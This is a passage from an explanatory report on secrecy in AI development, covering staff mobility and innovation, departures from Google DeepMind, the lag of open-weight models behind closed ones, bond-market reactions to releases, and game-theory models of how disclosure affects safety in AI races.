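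The two cases may differ largely because Apple had evidence from inside OpenAI, the new employer, and xAI had nothing comparable. OpenAI says Apple obtained the messages its suit relies on by monitoring Liu's personal account without permission after Liu had left. Hardware secrets are probably also easier to trace than training methods, since an engineering drawing identifies the device it belongs to.

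### Whether staff moves help innovation

When an engineer leaves a developer for a rival, the developer may lose part of its lead, but the rival gains knowledge it did not pay to produce, known as a spillover. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that such spillovers helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district around Boston. California, unlike Massachusetts, did not enforce non-competes, so its engineers could move quickly between companies and start new ones, taking what they knew with them. Each company would have preferred to keep its own staff, but all of them benefited from being in a district where engineers could move freely.

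Gilson's argument relies on comparing two places that also differed in their industries, customers and business culture. Better evidence that the law affects mobility comes from Michigan, which made non-competes enforceable in 1985, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009) that inventors there then changed jobs less often than inventors in comparable states. But this doesn't show that greater mobility produces more innovation, as Gilson also argues.

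In *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (2018), Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay tested more directly how stronger protection for employers affects innovation. They compared the patents of inventors in American states whose courts had adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine with those of inventors in other states, before and after the change. By this measure, stronger protection reduced innovation.

Their explanation differs from Gilson's. The results fit best with a change in personal incentives. An inventor who can move has a reason to build a record that will impress other employers, and that reason weakens if a court may block the move. The results did not support the idea that inventors produced less because fewer people moved and combined ideas from different companies. Some of the fall seems to have come from companies keeping inventions secret instead of patenting them, which does not necessarily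 mean they invented less.

This finding is compatible with Png's finding that a trade secret statute slightly increased research spending at some high-technology companies. Png measured company spending, Contigiani and colleagues measured inventors' patents, and the two studies examined different legal changes. Together they suggest that a law protecting secrets from theft may encourage research even if a law that keeps employees from leaving discourages it.

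Applying the result to AI requires some caution, because developers patent few of their training methods, so a fall in patenting would be a poor measure of their research. But AI researchers also rely on published work to show outsiders what they can do. If incentives work as Contigiani and colleagues suggest, a company that restricts publication and delays departures weakens its researchers' motivation in two ways.

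Staff moves also spread knowledge less widely than publication does. When a researcher leaves Google for Anthropic, Anthropic gains knowledge that does not reach a university laboratory or a small company that cannot match the salary. California's rule therefore reduces duplicated research mainly among companies that can afford to hire from one another.

### Departures from Google DeepMind

Secrecy may encourage people to leave. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical workers, published figures in August 2026 that seem to fit this idea. It used public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by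 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with DeepMind's tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have made the laboratory less attractive to research-minded staff. That is plausible, since many people joined DeepMind to do open-ended science, but the timing alone does not show that the rules caused the decline.

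A ratio of hires to departures can fall even if no more people leave. If a company loses 10 people in each of two periods but its hires drop from 120 to 20, the ratio falls from 12:1 to 2:1. OpenAI and Anthropic were also growing faster than DeepMind, which alone could have lowered DeepMind's share of hiring. The comparison starts in 2023, well before the publication rules became public in April 2025, so some of the decline may have happened before then.

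Current and former staff also gave Nolan other reasons for the departures, including large cash offers, the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public, low morale, and frustration over Google's position in the AI race. Competitive pressure may have led Google both to restrict publication and to move researchers from open-ended projects to Gemini. If so, the publication rules and the departures share a cause, and relaxing the rules might not persuade many people to stay.

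Where people went also casts doubt on the idea that they left mainly to work more openly. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI took 60% of those who left, but only Anthropic scored higher than Google in the 2025 Transparency Index. The Index is only a rough guide, because it measures what companies disclose about their models rather than how freely their researchers may publish. A better test would be whether DeepMind researchers whose papers were delayed by the new rules left more often than colleagues in similar jobs whose papers were not.

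## Secrecy, market entry and the length of a lead

A newcomer that cannot afford to hire a leading developer's researchers has to work out that developer's methods for itself. Critics of trade secrecy say this protects established developers from competition.

Hannah Ismael, who works on AI policy at Mozilla, argues in Compiler's *AI Action Summit Edition* (2025) that trade secret law's requirement of reasonable measures encourages secrecy, because companies meet it with confidentiality agreements and non-competes that make it harder for scarce experts to change employers. In CIGI's *AI, Innovation and the Public Good* (2025), the legal scholar Burcu Kilic also describes a market that is hard to enter, but mainly blames the concentration of computing power, data and cloud services in a few large companies. Kilic objects to secrecy itself in an earlier paper, *Into Uncharted Waters* (2024),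 which says that developers of language models choose trade secrets to preserve their advantage and that broad secrecy claims obstruct regulators.

Secrecy can limit competition in the way these critics suggest only if newcomers cannot get knowledge they need, buyers cannot compare products, or competition authorities cannot see how the market works.

### What newcomers lack

Most newcomers have far less computing power than the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. It argues that copying methods is unlikely to make up for a gap that large, partly because the leaders can copy too. If a published method halves the compute everyone needs, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute still has only a tenth as much as the leader.

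A newcomer can enter the market without matching the leader. Suppose a model good enough to sell costs $100 million to train, and a start-up has $60 million. A published method that halves the cost lets the start-up enter, even though the leader benefits as well. Disclosure could therefore increase the number of competitors without changing which one is ahead.

Secrecy also increases the compute a newcomer needs. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, and some of those experiments probably repeat what a richer rival has already learned. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many, so it is unclear how much less compute newcomers would need if rivals disclosed what they know.

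Rivals can often work out a method from limited information. Ho gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Even with a complete description of o1, they could not have caught up until they had trained a new model, which Ho suggests might take three months.

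Secrecy has given the richest developers little lead over one another. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 all scored between 156 and 157, and the companies released them within eight weeks of one another in early 2026. Meta's Muse Spark, released in the same period, scored 155. Secrecy probably hurts smaller developers more, since Mertens and colleagues found that private methods made the most difference among smaller models.

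Small companies also have secrets to protect, often with few other defences. The opinion article *How can we innovate if Canada does not properly protect intellectual property?* makes this case for a federal trade secrets law in Canada. If an AI start-up's method became known, a large developer could apply it with ten times the compute. Some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute as training runs get larger, so the large developer could gain more from the method than the start-up. This is a good argument against making start-ups publish their methods, but it doesn't justify secrecy by leading developers.

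### What buyers and competition authorities can see

Buyers can learn a lot about a model without knowing how the developer built it. They can try their own tasks on several models and compare the answers, speed and price. Many seem willing to switch. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering hundreds of models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests there in August, after Google had led for 51 weeks. These figures probably overstate how readily buyers switch across the whole market, because OpenRouter suits customers who like to switch. Most Claude users, for example, probably don't go through it.

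Some buyers find it hard to compare models. In a survey of about 1,400 developers for Mozilla's report, 18% named evaluating or comparing models as a challenge, while 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute. The published results do not show whether secrecy caused the difficulty. Secrecy probably matters most for things buyers cannot learn by trying a model, such as whether its training data included the test questions or could lead to lawsuits.

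Ismael's example of harm to buyers is the image generator Stable Diffusion, which sometimes produces a distorted version of Getty Images' watermark. Applications built on the model can inherit the fault, so one supplier's mistake can spread through a concentrated market. But the example is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy, because Stability AI had released the weights and trained the model on a public collection of images, and anyone could see the watermark.

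The evidence that secrecy stops competition authorities from understanding the market is weaker still. Kilic's closest example concerns the city of Seattle, which had an agreement with Lyft and Uber to receive quarterly reports on where rides began and ended. Lyft claimed that the reports were trade secrets. In 2016 an analyst asked the city for them to check whether the companies served communities of colour fairly, and a court blocked their release. Washington's Supreme Court overturned the order in 2018. The case shows that a trade secret claim can delay public access for a long time, but Seattle had a right to the reports throughout.

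National competition authorities have stronger powers. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their AI investments and partnerships, and published a report on them a year later. But an authority still has to know what to ask for, and secrecy may make that harder by leaving rivals and academics too poorly informed to alert it to a problem.

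### How far open models trail closed ones

The most common measure of a lead in AI is how far the best open-weight model is behind the best closed one. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

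The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI's researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. They treated an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored just under 152 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored just over 153 five months earlier, so K2.6 was more than five months behind by the stricter test.

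In September 2026 Mozilla reported a similar lag of about 4.4 months, using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. METR measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For closed models, this length has been doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that the best closed models can handle tasks longer than the best open ones can by a factor of

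2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74.

The length of tasks that open models can complete has been doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in just under a year, but trends this short often change. Mozilla campaigns for open-source software, though its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

The newest figures are similar. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. These figures for individual models are less reliable than an average over several months.

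The lag is longer for some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that range for GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the older GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

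Whether open models are catching up depends on how one measures it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each new generation in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning models. Among the first models that worked well as agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time halves with each generation, although six months is well over half of 8.5.

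Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag of open models rose slightly over a similar period, from three months in its 2025 analysis to four in 2026. The two results are compatible because OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest generation, so an open model could match the first one quickly and still be behind the newest.

### What the lag leaves out

An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

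Benchmarks may also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. On one expert-graded test of professional work in Mozilla's report, Fable led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time.

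Unreleased models make the true gap larger. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes keep their best models private for safety or commercial reasons. They also have a model for some time before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days for Anthropic's Mythos, counting to the release of Fable. The gap between the dates on which two developers finished comparable models is

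lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay.

A four-month lag between releases becomes a gap of nearly seven months between finished models if the closed developer delays release by 114 days and the open one by an assumed one month. The four-month lag matters more for sales because customers cannot buy an unreleased model, but a developer can use its own unreleased model to speed up its research.

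These figures don't measure how long a secret lasts, because open-weight developers usually have less compute as well as less information. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. Better methods can evidently replace a lot of compute, but some of the saving may have come from distillation. A lead of about four months would be too short for the developer in the earlier break-even example, which needed 5.2 months, but would be long enough if chips were scarce.

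### Why developers give away weights

A developer can have commercial reasons to give away a model that cost millions to train. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Krywko (2026) explains that releasing the weights would let other companies run K3 on their own chips, so the model could reach customers Moonshot could not serve itself. Cheap, widely available models also appeal to businesses that don't need the best one. Axios reported that most corporate AI work doesn't require the best model.

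Developers usually keep their data and training methods secret even when they release a model's weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. This secrecy helps explain why some influential open-weight developers scored poorly in the Transparency Index. A released model loses much of its commercial value when a better one appears a few months later, but the data and methods can help the developer build its next model.

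A newcomer that has a model's weights can run the model, adapt it to a particular job, study its architecture and sell access to it. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. According to Cloutier and colleagues, that was twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. Competition between hosts can also limit prices. DeepSeek raised its prices for model output in August, but other companies can charge less to run the models whose weights it has released.

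Weights do not reveal how the developer chose and filtered the training data, or which experiments failed. A newcomer can use the weights to enter the market for hosting or applications, but would have to rediscover much of the method to train a better model from scratch. Some licences also restrict what users may do. Meta promoted Llama 3 as open despite such restrictions, a practice Kilic calls "open washing" in the CIGI paper.

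A business that relies on open weights cannot count on the next version being open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company later released Muse Spark as a closed model. Alibaba has also kept some recent models closed. Baidu did the opposite, releasing open weights after DeepSeek's success.

### What market prices show

Financial markets offer indirect evidence on whether open-weight models change competition. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined US bond yields around 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, of which 23 were open-weight and 24 closed. A bond's yield is the return an investor gets by buying it at its current price. Björkegren followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Many of these periods overlapped, so the analysis treated each day's change in yield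 as

usual trend + effects of nearby open releases + effects of nearby closed releases + unexplained change.

Yields on 30-year US government bonds fell on average by a total of 13–18 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over the days around closed releases and rose by 11–15 around open ones. The difference is statistically significant, but the rise around open releases is only borderline significant. Corporate bonds showed a similar pattern. The pattern did not depend on any one release, and neither the models' test scores nor the developers' nationality explained it.

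One possible explanation is that open models allow more companies to invest in AI, which increases borrowing and pushes yields up. This would fit the idea that open weights make market entry easier. But yields also respond to expected growth, inflation and the risk of disaster, and Björkegren does not claim to know which explanation is right. Another problem is that the periods studied overlap. The 47 periods total nearly 1,500 trading days, about twice as many as the study covers, so a typical day fell within two of them.

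Share prices would be a more direct test, because investors should sell shares in established developers if they expect open models to reduce those companies' profits. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon fell around open releases relative to closed ones. But over the full period, Google's and Amazon's shares moved slightly the other way, and many of the results were too imprecise to rule out chance. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares at the time. The study also compares models by whether their weights were available, so it cannot show what would happen if developers published their methods.

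### Where secrecy limits competition

The evidence suggests that secrecy makes market entry more expensive for small developers, although nobody has measured by how much. It does not support the stronger claim that secrecy keeps well-funded companies out. Buyers lack some useful information, but they can still compare products and switch between them. There is little sign that secrecy has stopped competition authorities from investigating.

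Publishing methods would therefore most help companies and universities that already have enough compute to use them. Public investment in computing would probably do more for those that don't. Ismael recommends public investment in hardware, software and data, but also argues that a less concentrated market would not by itself make AI systems easier to scrutinise.

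## How disclosure changes the behaviour of rivals in a race

Because the leading developers are close in ability, learning about a rival's progress can change how fast a developer works and how carefully it tests. A developer that learns a rival is slightly ahead may hurry. If it learns that it is far behind, it may see no point in testing less carefully to catch up. If it can see a rival slow down, it may be willing to slow down too.

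Researchers have studied how rivals react to disclosure mainly with game theory, working out what each competitor would do if it expected the others to pursue their own interests. The results show what follows from a model's assumptions, but they don't measure how real developers behave.

### When everyone knows who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

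A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

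*s* − Δ ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster, while a leader that is 1 or more ahead chooses total safety. So a close race is very dangerous if both teams know it is close.

If teams know only their own capability, a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The danger comes when every team happens to be weak, since the winner will then have taken few precautions. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

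| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability µ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row but the least realistic, because frontier developers test their own models constantly. The last two columns better represent the choice between secrecy and disclosure. In those columns, disclosure doubles the risk when capability matters a great deal and teams hate to lose, but lowers it when capability matters less and teams are less hostile.

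### When a small lead is not decisive

In that race the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They consider two states developing a dangerous military technology. If one state's score is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, a 77% chance when *m* is 6, and a 98% chance when *m* is 20.

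Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back on safety. The second effect outweighs the first only when small leads are decisive. In the case they plot, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *m*, which measures how decisive a lead is, is above about 6, and safer below that. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety improves a state's odds of winning less, and closely matched states respond to this most strongly.

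It is hard to say how decisive a lead in AI is. So far, small leads have not settled the commercial race, because rivals have caught up within months and many customers can switch. That suggests *m* is low, in which case disclosing capabilities would reduce risk. But if a developer could use a slightly better model to speed up its own research until nobody could catch it, *m* would be high. The case for developers publishing how capable their unreleased models are therefore depends on how likely that is.

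Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser can cause one too, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This version of the model is closer to AI development, where several developers release powerful models and any of them could cause an accident.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that accurate public information might have prevented the rush. The mistaken belief can explain only part of the build-up, because the United States learned of its mistake in 1961 and still had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. With satellites,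 the United States made the opposite mistake. It underestimated Soviet progress and did not hurry until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower then gave the American satellite programme priority, and the first American satellite followed in January 1958. These cases show that news about a rival can change a government's pace, but not how much safety the government gave up.

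### Seeing a rival slow down

In both these models, each competitor makes a single choice. Real developers can watch each other and respond, so information can also help them show restraint. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated that they would favour a slowdown if their competitors slowed too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

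*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two companies would stop advancing their technology without an agreement. In its model, better technology brings each company more profit but raises the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Each company chooses when to stop and cannot start again. Beyond a certain level of technology, each would rather stop if the other stops too.

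If each company can see immediately when the other stops advancing, either can stop knowing that its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too, so neither goes further. If the news arrives slowly, the rival keeps advancing until it finds out, and the company that stopped loses profits without removing much of the danger. If detection is very slow, both may race until a disaster occurs, because neither can gain by stopping alone.

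Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped doesn't always encourage early stopping. Suppose each company thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. If it can find out quickly, it loses little by waiting for proof, so both may wait instead of stopping immediately. Fudenberg and Koh found that, at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make early stopping unsustainable, but even faster detection can make it sustainable again.

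Their later paper lets companies pause and restart. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, as a fraction of the fastest speed at which companies can develop AI. There is a risk of disaster only while the most capable model is ahead of safety research. Let *G* be the yearly rate at which both companies' profits grow when they race at full speed, and let λ be the yearly risk, which for simplicity is constant whenever there is any. Both companies then earn more by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if

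λ > (1 − *g*)*G*.

If *G* is 20% and safety research moves at half of full speed, the companies jointly prefer restraint only when the risk exceeds about 10% a year. The threshold is high partly because the companies count only their own lost profits. A company that also cared about harm to the public would accept less risk.

Two rival companies may each be tempted to pull ahead even when both would gain from restraint, and secrecy strengthens that temptation. Fudenberg and Koh considered a case in which a company's internal progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets the company build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Such delays can last for months, as the one before GPT-4's release did.

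The apparent contradiction with Armstrong and colleagues arises because the two results concern different uses of information. A team that makes a single decision can use knowledge of its rival only to judge how much to skimp on safety, while a company in a continuing race can also use it to reward restraint and respond to a breach. Disclosing current development speed, such as the size of training runs under way, is therefore more likely to support a slowdown than announcing a capability once. *The simple game theory of AI race*, a 2026 working paper by Biais, Landier and Vives, is part of the same research on how gaps in what rivals can observe affect risk-taking and restraint.

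There is little experimental evidence on how disclosure changes rivals' behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked players' unsafe choices to their opponent's behaviour and their own position in the race, but these findings came from exploratory analysis, not preregistered hypotheses. The race was also short, and the risk fell on the player who took it rather than on everyone. The researchers varied only the size of that risk, so the experiment cannot show whether players would have acted more safely without information about each other.

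### A warning that also reveals progress

Sometimes a developer that wants to disclose only a danger also reveals its own progress. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. The announcement gave software makers a reason to act, but it also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

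*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models disclosure in a race between two laboratories. One laboratory tests its AI and sometimes finds proof of a hazard. It also knows whether its own research has reached an advanced stage, which its rival cannot see. If the laboratory has proof, it can warn the public or stay silent. A warning proves the hazard but does not directly reveal the laboratory's progress. Defenders act on the warning, and the rival then either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates its next research effort.

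The example below uses invented values, with money in millions of dollars.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of hazard findings that come from advanced laboratories | 0.6 |
| u | Probability of facing an advanced laboratory at which the rival breaks even by accelerating | 0.5 |
| b | What a laboratory gains by warning, before costs | 2, then 3 |
| k | Cost of preparing a warning, equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | C = 10 |
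| K_H | Loss to an advanced laboratory if the rival accelerates | 2 |
| K_L | Loss to a less advanced laboratory if the rival accelerates | 1 |
| x | Probability that the rival accelerates after a warning | The model determines this |

The rival's threshold *u* comes from its own costs and gains. Suppose that accelerating is worth $10 million if the other laboratory is advanced and nothing if it is not. Accelerating costs $2 million, and a confirmed hazard adds $3 million in expected losses from an accident. The rival breaks even when the probability that the laboratory is advanced, times 10, equals 5, so *u* is 0.5. In general,

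u = (c + h − v_L) ÷ (v_H − v_L),

where c is the ordinary cost of accelerating, h is the extra cost once the hazard is confirmed, and v_H and v_L are the gains from accelerating against an advanced and a less advanced laboratory. Proof of a hazard therefore makes the rival more cautious. It accelerates only if the warning also makes an advanced competitor sufficiently likely.

A laboratory with proof warns if its cost *k* is no more than its gain minus the expected loss from pursuit, b − K_H·x or b − K_L·x. The shares of findings that advanced and less advanced laboratories report are therefore

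z_H = (b − K_H·x) ÷ C and z_L = (b − K_L·x) ÷ C.

Advanced laboratories have more to lose, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and judges the probability that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to be

q·z_H ÷ (q·z_H + (1 − q)·z_L).

If *q* were no higher than *u*, the rival would never accelerate after a warning. Here *q* is higher, and Ding shows that the rival accelerates with probability b/b†, or with certainty once b reaches b†, where

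b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.1 = 4.

With a reward of 2, the rival accelerates after half of all warnings. Advanced laboratories report 10% of their findings and the others report 15%. Out of 1,000 findings, 600 come from advanced laboratories and produce 60 warnings, and the other 400 also produce 60. After a warning, the rival therefore believes there is exactly a 50% chance that it faces an advanced laboratory.

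Raising the reward to 3 raises the chance of pursuit to 0.75. Advanced laboratories now report 15% of their findings and the others 22.5%, which gives 90 warnings from each group, so the rival's belief is still 0.5. Warnings have grown by half, from 120 to 180, but the rival accelerates more than twice as often, 135 times instead of 60.

The rival's belief that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory stays at 0.5 because the rival adjusts how often it accelerates until the belief returns to that level. If the rival still accelerated only half the time, the higher reward would lead advanced laboratories to send 120 warnings and the others 100. The belief would rise to about 0.55, and the rival would want to accelerate every time. But if it accelerated every time, advanced laboratories would send only 60 warnings and the others 80. The belief would fall to about 0.43, and accelerating would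 no longer benefit the rival. An acceleration probability of 0.75 is the only one at which the rival has no reason to change its response.

A regulator that looked only at the published warnings could easily miss this and might conclude that the reward had done no harm. It would see more warnings, all accurate, from the same mix of laboratories as before.

### Subsidies and accident risk

More acceleration doesn't necessarily mean more accidents, because defenders also act on each warning. In Ding's numerical example, a warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points and acceleration raises it by 4, so a warning reduces overall risk only if the rival accelerates less than three-quarters of the time.

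Part of the reward *b* is the laboratory's own gain from a lower risk of an accident. If an accident would cost it $25 million, cutting the risk by 3 percentage points saves it $0.75 million on average. The rest is an outside reward, such as a subsidy. The table applies the accident figures to the example.

| Outside reward ($ million) | Total reward b | Warnings per 1,000 findings | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in expected accidents per 1,000 findings |
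|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 45 | 19% | −1.01 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 90 | 38% | −1.35 |
| 1.25 | 2 | 120 | 50% | −1.20 |
| 2.25 | 3 | 180 | 75% | 0 |
| 2.75 | 3.5 | 210 | 88% | +1.05 |

A small subsidy for warnings reduces the risk because the extra warnings help more than the extra pursuit harms. Beyond a total reward of 1.5, pursuit grows too quickly, and a large subsidy undoes the benefit. Ding finds that a subsidy helps only if the laboratory bears a small enough share of the losses from an accident. If its own potential losses are large, it already has enough reason to warn, and any subsidy raises the risk.

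Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk in Ding's model. A laboratory that warns spends resources preparing the warning and may lose business to a faster rival. It would accept this only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely, even after the rival reacts. However, when *b* is no higher than K_L, as in the first row, there is also an equilibrium in which every laboratory stays silent, because its rival would take any warning as a sign that the laboratory is advanced and would accelerate. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from warning.

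If laboratories had to publish every finding, they could no longer choose which ones to disclose. The rival would know that 60% of warnings came from advanced laboratories and would accelerate after every warning. In the example, each published finding would then raise accident risk by one percentage point, or ten expected accidents per 1,000 findings. If defenders could cut the risk by more than 4 percentage points, the same rule would reduce accidents. The case for compulsory publication therefore depends heavily on how much a warning helps defenders reduce the risk.

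Laboratories can avoid signalling to a rival by disclosing confidentially to defenders. Suppose they can choose between a public warning, which lowers risk by 3 points, and a confidential report, which reaches fewer defenders and lowers it by 2. Both earn the same subsidy of $2.25 million. Before counting any loss from pursuit, the confidential report is worth $0.25 million less to the laboratory. If the rival pursues with probability *x*, a public warning costs an advanced laboratory an expected $2*x* million, so it prefers the confidential report when *x* is above 12.5%. If the rival pursued more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, only less advanced laboratories would issue public warnings, and pursuit would be unprofitable.

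The chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from 75% to 12.5%. Laboratories make 230 public warnings and 50 confidential reports per 1,000 findings, and expected accidents fall by 6.75 instead of staying the same. The calculation assumes that confidential reports never reach the rival.

### What the results depend on

Ding's conclusions assume that the rival can still catch up. If the reporting laboratory were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage the rival. The assumption is plausible for the leading developers because they are close to one another, but less so for a small company with a tenth of their compute.

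Advanced laboratories must also lose more than others when a rival accelerates, or they would have no special reason to stay silent. The belief stays the same as the reward grows under the narrower assumption that every potential rival has the same threshold for accelerating. If rivals' costs differ, the belief rises a little. Warnings and pursuit still increase together under fairly general assumptions about the cost of reporting.

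Nobody has measured the values that determine whether warnings help or harm, such as the effect of a rival's acceleration on accident risk. The model also includes only two laboratories, each making a single decision. In a longer race, a laboratory might hold back after a rival's warning in the hope that the rival would do the same for it later, as in the work of Fudenberg and Koh.

The Mythos Preview announcement differs from a warning in the race model because Anthropic also published summaries of Mythos Preview's test results, so rivals learned about Anthropic's progress directly instead of inferring it from the warning. The announcement also brought Anthropic publicity, which counts as an outside reward. If Altman was right to call it marketing, the argument that a voluntary warning must reduce risk may not apply, although the warning may still have reduced it.

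About a week after the announcement, OpenAI expanded a programme it had run since February, which gives trusted users access to its models for cyber defence. Wider access for defenders does not mean that OpenAI sped up its research. As Ding acknowledges, public records cannot show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

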